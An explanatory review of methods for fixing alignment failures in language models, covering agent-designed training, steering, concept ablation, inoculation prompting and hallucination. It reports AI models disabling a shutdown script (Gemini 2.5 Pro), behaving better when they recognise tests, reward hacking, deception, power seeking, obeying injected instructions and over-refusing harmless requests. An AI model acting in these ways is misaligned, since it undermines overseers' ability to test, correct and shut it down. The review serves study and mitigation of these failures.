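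DPO makes sense when people can compare answers more easily than they can write ideal ones, or when the developer needs to make a specific bad answer less likely. The preference score alone is a poor guide to when to stop training. *Capability Traps in DPO* followed three open models through training and found that one model's logical ability fell sharply as its preference score rose.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

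The strongest recent evidence for training on behavior comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study published under the Anthropic Fellows Program. In the study, AI agents designed training methods against ten kinds of failure. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The rules barred agents from training on benchmark data or on answers written by a stronger model.

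| Failure | What the model does | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
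| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
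| Sycophancy | Caves to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

All the models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and for each failure the researchers chose the one with the most room to improve. The last column combines results from three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, where 1 is a perfect score,

closed fraction = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before),

so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, found by multiplying the n fractions together and taking the nth root. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its score is zero.

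The researchers then checked whether the gains carried over to new conditions. Each failure had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, that tested for the same failure in a different setting. For example, the prompt injection benchmark used a model operating tools. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Methods also worked for training other models that were 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

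Another test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length. Of all the tests, this one is the least biased by the choice of methods, because the researchers had used the held-out benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri.

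Both methods closed about four-fifths of the gap on their benchmarks, but in three-turn audits the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. For both failures, a method from the middle of the rankings did about as well in the audit as the winner. The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones well, but further gains among the decent methods had little visible effect on conversations.

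### One benchmark or several

Optimizing several benchmarks at once appears to have made the methods generalize. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. Of the two other benchmarks in the suite, one got worse, with the gap widening by 12%, and the other improved by only 2%. Yet the same method closed 69% of the gap on the held-out test with tools, so a developer running only that test would have concluded that the fix generalized well.

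A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a more consistent result. Three teams of agents each optimized for a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks, respectively. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three held-out refusal benchmarks, where its score stayed, on average, within 0.03 of the untrained model's.

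Methods could also easily score higher on a single benchmark by refusing more requests. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the methods they accepted.

The same trade-off appeared when teams spent a week trying to fix ten safety problems at once in much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Average audit scores fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the 32-billion model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the 72-billion model. In the 32-billion model, the best acceptable method scored 22% on a combined measure of the gap closed. Another method scored 48% but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Fixing one problem rarely made another much worse, so the main conflict was between safety and helpfulness.

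### What the capability check let through

The agents also had to preserve the model's scores on three capability tests: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for grade-school mathematics and IFEval for following precise instructions. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

All ten winning methods passed the capability check, but all ten lowered instruction-following scores. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. The test had only 200 prompts, so the check would not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Mathematics scores also fell by 10 points after the training against reward hacking. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but the results don't support a claim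 that strong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but cannot show that capability is unchanged.

No single drop in instruction-following was statistically significant, but drops in all ten cases are hard to attribute to chance. If the training had no effect and the results were independent, the probability of ten drops would be about 1 in 1,024. The true probability is higher because several of the fixes started from the same model and all used the same test prompts.

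The deception method shows how hard this side effect can be to avoid. Its agent built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, then trained the model to correct the false statements and continue from the true ones. The agent also included harmless formatting instructions for the model to follow, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore all added text. The model's instruction-following score still fell by roughly 10 points.

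### Where training on behavior meets internal edits

Many of the methods relied partly on changing the model's internals. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to the direction that controls refusal. For sycophancy, they nearly always trained the model on its own answers, but 74% of their methods also used steering, typically to make a less sycophantic version of the model that could supply better training targets. The study is therefore evidence for training guided by behavioral scores, but weaker evidence of what training on examples alone can do.

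The researchers tested this on sycophancy by restricting what agents could use. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap when agents could construct any data, and 6.0% when they could use only public datasets. The best method closed 18.7% when agents could also train the model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy, which might be given the same question without the user's pressure. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4% and used steering to build the copy. The type of training therefore seems to have mattered more than the data, though each condition had one run and the comparison covered one failure in one small model.

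A finding about the model's internals also guided the best human proposal for reducing deception. In an earlier experiment on the same model, patching in activations from a neutral prompt had raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. The proposer concluded that the model still held the right belief under pressure, and suggested training it to answer as it would without the pressure, though the training used only text.

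### The comparison with human researchers

The human proposals came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not see results and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with 20% for six human researchers. The agents' average uses the best result from each long search, while the humans' average uses single attempts. Anthropic puts the agents'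 advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

A fairer experiment compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so the agents' advantage probably came more from repeated testing than from better initial ideas. This is encouraging for developers with good benchmarks and enough computing power.

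### Training an early Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, while the developers of the open Tulu-3 models used about 300,000 preference pairs.

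The result suggests that a small, well-chosen dataset can have a large effect, but the two versions of Opus 4.8 are not equally safe. Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and that audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic describes the method as roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure, but the production procedure must also address problems that the audit did not measure.

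### An earlier agent, and what remains untested

Five months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that starts from a single example of bad behavior. It generates similar harmful prompts and harmless counterparts, then adjusts the mix of data and the training settings. Its sycophancy data included conversations in which the user was right to correct the model, so that a model could not score well by contradicting every user. The agent cut Qwen-2.5-7B's sycophancy rate on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42%, with little change in general knowledge.

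A3 also directly compares prompting with training. On types of sycophancy prompt held out for testing, the fine-tuned model failed 5.3% of the time. When the agent instead put 20 chosen examples in the prompt, the model failed 35% of the time.

The agent did less well on Llama-3.1-8B. It had to devote 85% of the training data to preserving general ability, and it reduced sycophancy by only a little over two percentage points. Reusing settings tuned for the Qwen model cut Llama's score on a knowledge test from 46% to 12%. Chen and colleagues let their agents change the training method as well as the data, and tested the results on more failures and models.

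Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because He and colleagues saw caving partly return after further training. Chen and colleagues also did not measure capabilities beyond knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, or failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Success on new benchmarks and in audits makes it more likely that some of the methods changed a cause, but the evaluations measured only behavior, so they cannot rule out suppression.

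## Fixes made inside: steering, targeted training and control of what is learned

Training on good examples doesn't specify how the model should change internally. Developers who want more control can alter activations while the model runs, limit which weights training may update, or intervene during training so that the model learns a different solution. Most of these methods start from a diagnosis of the internal cause, so a mistaken diagnosis can lead developers to choose the wrong fix.

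### Steering a model while it runs

To steer a model, a developer first needs a direction. Zhang and colleagues describe a common recipe, the difference of means. The developer collects prompts that bring out a behavior and prompts that bring out its opposite, averages the activations for each group at one layer, and subtracts:

direction = average activation with the behavior − average activation without it.

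As the model runs, the developer then changes the activations at that layer with the formula

h′ = h + a d,

where h is the original activation, d is the direction (here scaled to length 1) and a is the dose. A positive dose strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it.

Suppose activations had only two entries. A model caves on two prompts, with activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and resists on two others, with activations (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the difference is (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing the difference by 5 gives d = (0.8, 0.6). An activation's position along d is 0.8 times its first entry plus 0.6 times its second. The average caving activation lies at 6.4 and the average resisting one at 1.4, so a dose of −5 moves the caving average onto the resisting one.

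| Original activation | Position along d | Dose of −5 | Dose of −5 with a gate | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving: (4, 5) | 6.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (−0.96, 1.28) |
| Resisting: (2, 0) | 1.6 | (−2, −3) | (2, 0) | (0.72, −0.96) |

The dose moves the caving activation onto one of the model's ordinary resisting activations. But it also pushes the resisting activation to −3.4, well outside the range of the four examples. A gate prevents this by applying the dose only when the position exceeds a threshold, here 3.9, halfway between the two averages. Different failures may need different corrections, so after determining whether to intervene, *FineSteer* (2026) builds a steering vector for the particular query from the main patterns in a set of existing vectors.

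The last column shows a related method, ablation, which removes the direction altogether:

h′ = h − (d · h) d,

where d · h is the position along d. The developer doesn't have to choose a dose, but every activation ends up at position 0, including those that were fine at 1.6.

Neither a gate nor ablation can help if the direction mixes two properties. In the example, a dose of −5 lowers the second entry by 3. If that entry also tracked how much evidence the user had given, the model might ignore good corrections along with bad hints. Zhang and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The pronouns changed as expected, but the model's answer about the patient's risk of depression also changed, from yes to no.

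Choosing the layer and dose takes trial and error. At an early layer the model may not yet have computed the property being steered, and at a late one few layers remain to use the change. The best layer can also differ between behaviors. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work and steered sycophancy at layer 20 and hallucination at layer 16 of the same 28-layer model. Pinto (2026) notes in *Present but Rescaled* that developers set doses almost entirely in single-turn chat, although the models increasingly work as agents with tools. A dose that works in chat therefore needs retesting before a developer relies on it in an agent.

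A large model can also undo steering partway through an answer. In one set of experiments, researchers strengthened an internal feature unrelated to the question, such as one for culinary terms when the user asked about organizing closets. Smaller models kept writing about the wrong topic. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models tested, was much more likely to write something like "wait, that's not right" and return to the question.

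Steering takes little compute and is easy to reverse, which makes it useful for experiments. Zhang and colleagues consider it more sensitive to prompt wording than weight changes are, and more prone to side effects.

### Training only selected components

Targeted fine-tuning makes a lasting change but restricts where it can happen. Zhang and colleagues write the update as

new weights = old weights + mask × change,

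where the mask is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for the rest. The developer chooses the change that minimizes

loss on the target behavior + λ × loss from disturbing other behavior.

A larger λ puts more weight on preserving what the model already does well.

The developer first scores each component, for instance by how many failures patching it reverses, and selects those with the highest scores. Training then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and multiplies it by the mask. Suppose three weights have gradients of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary training would change them by −0.04, +0.02 and −0.01. If the mask selects only the first weight, the changes are −0.04, 0 and 0. Some training algorithms also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so the developer has to apply the mask to that change too.

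Researchers working on a translation system found the layers most relevant to a pair of languages, scored the neurons in those layers by how strongly they were tied to each language, and updated only the relevant neurons during training. This reduced interference between languages. Other researchers have tuned selected neurons and attention heads in the same way to reduce flattery.

The mask limits which weights change, but a change to one head still alters the input to every later layer. If the selected components do not cause the behavior, training may fail or produce the right answers by moving the behavior elsewhere. As noted earlier, the place where a model stores a fact can be a poor place to edit it, and the same may be true of behaviors.

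A small forum experiment from August 2026 shows that the choice of score matters. A researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice and ran the original model on the same questions. The researcher divided the model into 1,008 parts, each an attention head or a slice of a feed-forward layer, and searched for a small set that would restore good advice when their values were copied from the original model. The researcher selected 17 parts, all attention heads. Copying their values raised the number of safe answers on 36 held-out questions from 3 to 27. The original model gave 30.

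The parts that the bad training had changed most were not the ones that affected the behavior most (rank correlation −0.17), so a mask based on the size of the weight changes would probably have selected the wrong parts. A single direction was also a poor substitute for the 17 heads. When the researcher removed the direction that separated the two models, safe answers rose from 1 to 6 on 15 sample questions, and 5 answers remained unsafe.

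This is at best a partial repair. The method needs both models in memory, and the researcher did not build a version that changes the weights. Copying the heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions far more than copying random parts did, which suggests that some of the effect was not specific to medical advice.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

The fixes above act on a model that has already learned the unwanted behavior. Another option is to prevent the model from learning it, even when the training data encourages it. The standard test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on other subjects, as described earlier for GPT-4o. The challenge is to teach the model the narrow task without causing this wider change.

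Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced in 2025, begins with a search for directions in the model's activations. The search uses either principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler features. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts. In the insecure-code experiment, some of these directions were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. The researchers needed no examples of the harmful answers the model would later give.

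They then fine-tune the model while removing all the selected directions at once. If u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concepts, the formula is

h′ = h − (u₁ · h) u₁ − (u₂ · h) u₂ − …

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the removal applies both when the model computes its answer and when training computes gradients backward through the network. Later layers cannot read the removed concepts at the point of removal, and earlier layers get no gradient signal to write them there. After training, the model runs without the removal.

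The developers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B on unmodified insecure code. Both models still learned to write insecure code, but they showed about a tenth as much misalignment as after ordinary fine-tuning. Principal component analysis, which worked better than the autoencoder here, reduced misalignment 18-fold for Qwen and sixfold for Mistral.

CAFT might work simply by making a model learn less. To check this, the researchers trained comparison models on fewer insecure examples. Among models that wrote insecure code at the same rate, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Directions that the researchers selected by reading also worked better than random directions or the ones ranked highest by an automatic method.

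The developers also tried tasks where all of the training data contained a false cue. In one, a model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but gender and profession always went together in the training sentences, so stereotypes also gave the right answers. In the other, the prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn to ignore one. The developers then reversed the cue in the test. Ordinary fine-tuning usually produced the wrong solution, while CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal component analysis on these tasks.

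Both solutions fit every training example, so the data did not distinguish the right one from the wrong one. The researchers supplied that information by choosing which concept to remove. This is CAFT's main strength, but the method depends on finding a direction that isolates the concept. It failed when the two questions were about pronouns and subject-verb agreement, because the researchers could not separate the features for these two grammatical topics. A model may also find a way around the removal or learn a different bad solution that nobody anticipated. For emergent misalignment, the researchers expect examples of good behavior to work better, and they propose CAFT for cases where such examples are unavailable.

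### Adding the unwanted trait during training

In 2025, researchers in a program run by Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination or malice. In ordinary steering, a developer subtracts the vector for an unwanted trait while the finished model runs. In preventative steering, the developer adds that vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward.

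The earlier two-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data rewards a position of 6.4 along the caving direction and the model starts at 1.4. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply the missing 5. If the developer adds 5d during training, training doesn't need to move the weights in that direction, and the model is still at 1.4 when the developer removes the vector. The model can still learn other things from the same data. According to *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), a model can fit bad data either by learning the narrow task alone or by changing more broadly.

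Although CAFT removes a direction and preventative steering adds one, the two may work partly for the same reason. In follow-up experiments, CAFT's developers separated its effect on the model's activations from its effect on the gradients. In one model, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, changing the activations alone did nothing, but blocking the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The developers do not know why the two models differ.

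Preventative steering appears to reduce a model's general knowledge only slightly. In a small test by the developers, a model scored 72.4 on MMLU before training, 68.8 after ordinary training on correct medical answers, and 72.3 after training on the same answers with a strong "evil" vector applied. Both kinds of training cut its rate of medical mistakes from 12% to 4%.

Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering also leaves safety unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the rate of the trait to 89–100%. The largest dose of preventative steering lowered sycophancy to 28–76%, but hallucination only to 70–95%.

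Steering afterward reduced both traits to below 6%, usually with little loss of coherence. But the comparison is unfair because Tang and colleagues applied this steering to the original models, where the traits appeared only 4% to 34% of the time. Their results don't show which method would work better on a model that has already learned the trait.

They also found that steering had a large side effect on refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4% on the standard HarmBench test, while the hallucination rate remained at 77%. Much of this drop may have come from reversing damage done by the hallucination training data, since the same model complied with only 20% of harmful requests after training on sycophancy data. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests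 from 8% to 12%. General knowledge barely changed in either model, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both effects. Each result comes from a single run.

### Changing what is learned with a prompt

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea but needs no access to activations. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

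They also trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misalignment for all three, while the models still learned the narrow tasks. One dataset contained only unusual tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, so the method can work even when the examples are not harmful in themselves.

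Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training pushes the model less strongly to adopt it as general behavior. In support of this explanation, they found that an instruction describing the insecure code worked, while a similarly worded one that did not mention the flaw had no benefit. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against learning Spanish. A similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less successful.

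A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterward. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute before choosing one for a full training run. Riché and colleagues cite a study in which the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning.

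But the result may be suppression. Tan and colleagues could bring back wider misalignment in models trained on insecure code with the prompt "You write secure code." Riché and colleagues found that even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring the trait back, as could harmless prompts that shared keywords or sentence structure with the training instruction. The model still seems to have learned the trait, which it shows under certain prompts.

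Riché and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves no prompt to act as a trigger. They train a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it to the model during the main training. A second set of weights learns the task, and they then discard the first set. In one test, a model trained on French text in a cipher learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed in that test because it relies on a prompt that elicits the trait, and the model could not write the cipher when asked.

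| Method | During training | In use | Main weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Remove directions for unwanted concepts | No intervention | Some concepts are hard to isolate |
| Preventative steering | Add the direction for the unwanted trait | Vector removed | Often only partial suppression; refusals can change |
| Inoculation prompting | Ask for the unwanted trait | Instruction removed | Related prompts can bring the trait back |
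| Inoculation adapter | Attach frozen weights that produce the trait | Those weights removed | Less of the wanted trait remains |

Riché and colleagues compared all four methods in nine settings. Their basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits and created no new triggers in the three settings where they looked for them. Variants that kept more of the wanted trait created some new triggers. On average, CAFT did worse than the other three methods, but results varied widely between settings and the confidence intervals were wide. For that reason, and because Riché and colleagues developed the adapters themselves, the comparison is weak evidence for a general ranking.

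### The case for simpler methods

Internal methods take more work than a prompt, and they do not always perform better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the request and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

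score = 3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/request + 1/concept),

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one that is all about baseball and ignores the request scores nothing. This penalizes heavy doses of steering, which strengthen the concept at the expense of the request.

Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for steering with a difference of means and 0.165 for steering with features from sparse autoencoders. Prompting also beat fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter.

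Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test had underrated sparse autoencoders because many of their features had poor labels. They relabeled features by matching them to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, the autoencoders performed almost as well as the fine-tuned adapter but worse than prompting. The procedure kept only the features with the best matches and signs of a strong effect on output, so it shows that good features can steer well, but not that a developer will find one for any given behavior.

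AxBench is also an easy test for prompts, because developers train chat models to follow instructions like "write about baseball." Unsafe behavior may persist despite instructions. In the forum experiment on medical advice, a system prompt asking for safe answers only reduced the unsafe ones from 29 to 23 out of 36. Putting three examples of safe answers in the prompt worked much better, leaving 9 unsafe. Removing a single direction left 18, and copying the 17 heads left 1. A developer should therefore try more than one kind of prompt before concluding that the fix must be internal.

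Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reached a similar view about research in general. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. That measure did not show whether the autoencoders were useful. Probes built from their features were expected to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly did not. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team still finds them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but now recommends measuring progress on a concrete task and trying the simplest methods first.

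*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a case in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The steering made the measurement more realistic without repairing the model, and a temporary change was enough for that purpose.

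In another case, the team fixed the behavior by changing the prompt, without using an internal method. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a series of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

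The 2026 critique *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach compares interpretability with methods that don't have its overhead, so that research survives if it improves a score, whether or not it explains anything. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce larger breakthroughs and does not want all of it to stop. A developer choosing a fix today still has good reason to prefer a prompt if it works as well as an interpretability method. The objection matters more when the available tests cannot distinguish repair from suppression, because an interpretability method that scores no better than a prompt may still show whether the cause has changed.

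## Hallucination

Researchers have proposed causes of hallucination inside the model, in the facts used to fine-tune it, and in the way developers score its answers. Each proposed cause suggests a different fix and would explain different errors, such as answering when the model should decline or losing a fact it had learned.

### A signal for what the model knows

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default makes the model say it cannot answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities inhibit this circuit, so the model answers. When the question names an unknown person, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model said quite consistently that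 Batkin plays chess.

The signal can also fail on its own. If the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the name alone may switch off the default refusal, and the model then makes something up. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports directions for known and unknown entities in a pretrained base model. Changing the same directions in the chat version made it refuse or hallucinate, so chat training seems to have built refusal on a signal the base model already had.

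This account suggests two fixes: make the signal more accurate, or give it more influence over the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the signal's influence in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first word, they compute

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an "I don't know."

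A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models thus have information about which questions they cannot answer, but they still answered about 30% of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers traced the margin to a circuit that typically contains about 5% of a model's components. Components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, and the later components that favor declining often fail to overcome their lead. Amplifying the declining components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. As with a fixed hint weight, improving results on one kind of case worsened them on the other.

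### Scoring that rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes the persistence of hallucination to tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test question is about a stranger's birthday, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with zero for "I don't know." Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

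A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right,

expected score of answering = p − c × (1 − p).

If a wrong answer loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, and when it is more than 75% sure if the penalty is three points. With the one-point penalty, the birthday guess has an expected score of −0.99.

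OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show the scores the formula gives for the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

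Any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the ranking. The comparison shows how scoring can favor guessing, but the two models differ in many ways, so it doesn't show that scoring made o4-mini guess.

OpenAI recommends changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because a few new tests would have little effect alongside hundreds that reward guessing. The company acknowledges that evaluations do not cause hallucinations directly. Evaluations influence what developers train for, so new scoring would help only through later training, and nobody knows yet how large the effect would be.

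*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, traces the origin of false statements to pretraining rather than to incentives. A pretrained model that cannot tell a false statement from a true one will sometimes produce the false one. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows that this happens even with error-free training data. Facts without repeated support, such as one-off details, lead to unavoidable errors, while regular patterns such as grammar do not. Scoring still matters because a model can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer.

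### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can cause hallucination by damaging a model's existing knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned models on 8,000 known facts, which the models could already recall, and 8,000 new ones. They tested the models on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%.

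The simplest fix is to keep unfamiliar facts out of the data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites two ways of doing so: replace the reference answers with ones that the base model generates, or remove claims about which the model is uncertain. If the model needs to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which keeps it close to a frozen copy of itself from early in fine-tuning:

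loss = ordinary training loss + λ × distance from the copy's token probabilities.

Self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers preserved the old facts equally well, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. On Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training.

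Kaplan and colleagues then tested three explanations. If the model was learning to answer whether or not it knows, any unfamiliar facts should do harm. If it was running out of capacity, the number of facts should matter most. The third possibility was that new facts interfere with similar old ones. The researchers taught the model invented facts about places with either city-like names, such as "Bergadena," or codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42." The city-like names damaged its knowledge of real cities, and the damage grew with the number of facts. The codes did almost no damage, even with a million facts.

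This is good evidence that interference causes the forgetting, and it explains why a fix that limits changes to the model's outputs helps. But the researchers counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly, so their experiments are weaker evidence about why a model makes up answers to questions it could never answer.

### Instructions, retrieval and training to abstain

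Developers can also try to reduce hallucination without deciding what causes it. The easiest method is to tell the model to admit when it is unsure. This helps most when the prompt contributes to the problem. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* distinguishes hallucinations caused by vague or misleading prompts from those that originate in the model.

An instruction cannot make a model good at judging its own claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemma-3-12B more than a million false or unsupported claims from its own answers. They told it that a student had made each claim and that a grader had flagged it as a possible hallucination. Gemma kept 39% of the claims, withdrew 13%, usually correctly, and tried to correct the other 48%. Only 15% of the corrections that the researchers graded fully succeeded.

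Retrieval gives the model relevant documents to answer from, and a citation check compares each claim with the passage it cites. The check can catch an invented source or a claim that goes beyond the text, but not an error that the model copies from a mistaken document. Retrieval can also return a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer. Nguyen and colleagues included questions with such passages, and the smallest Llama model did worst on these at telling whether a question was answerable.

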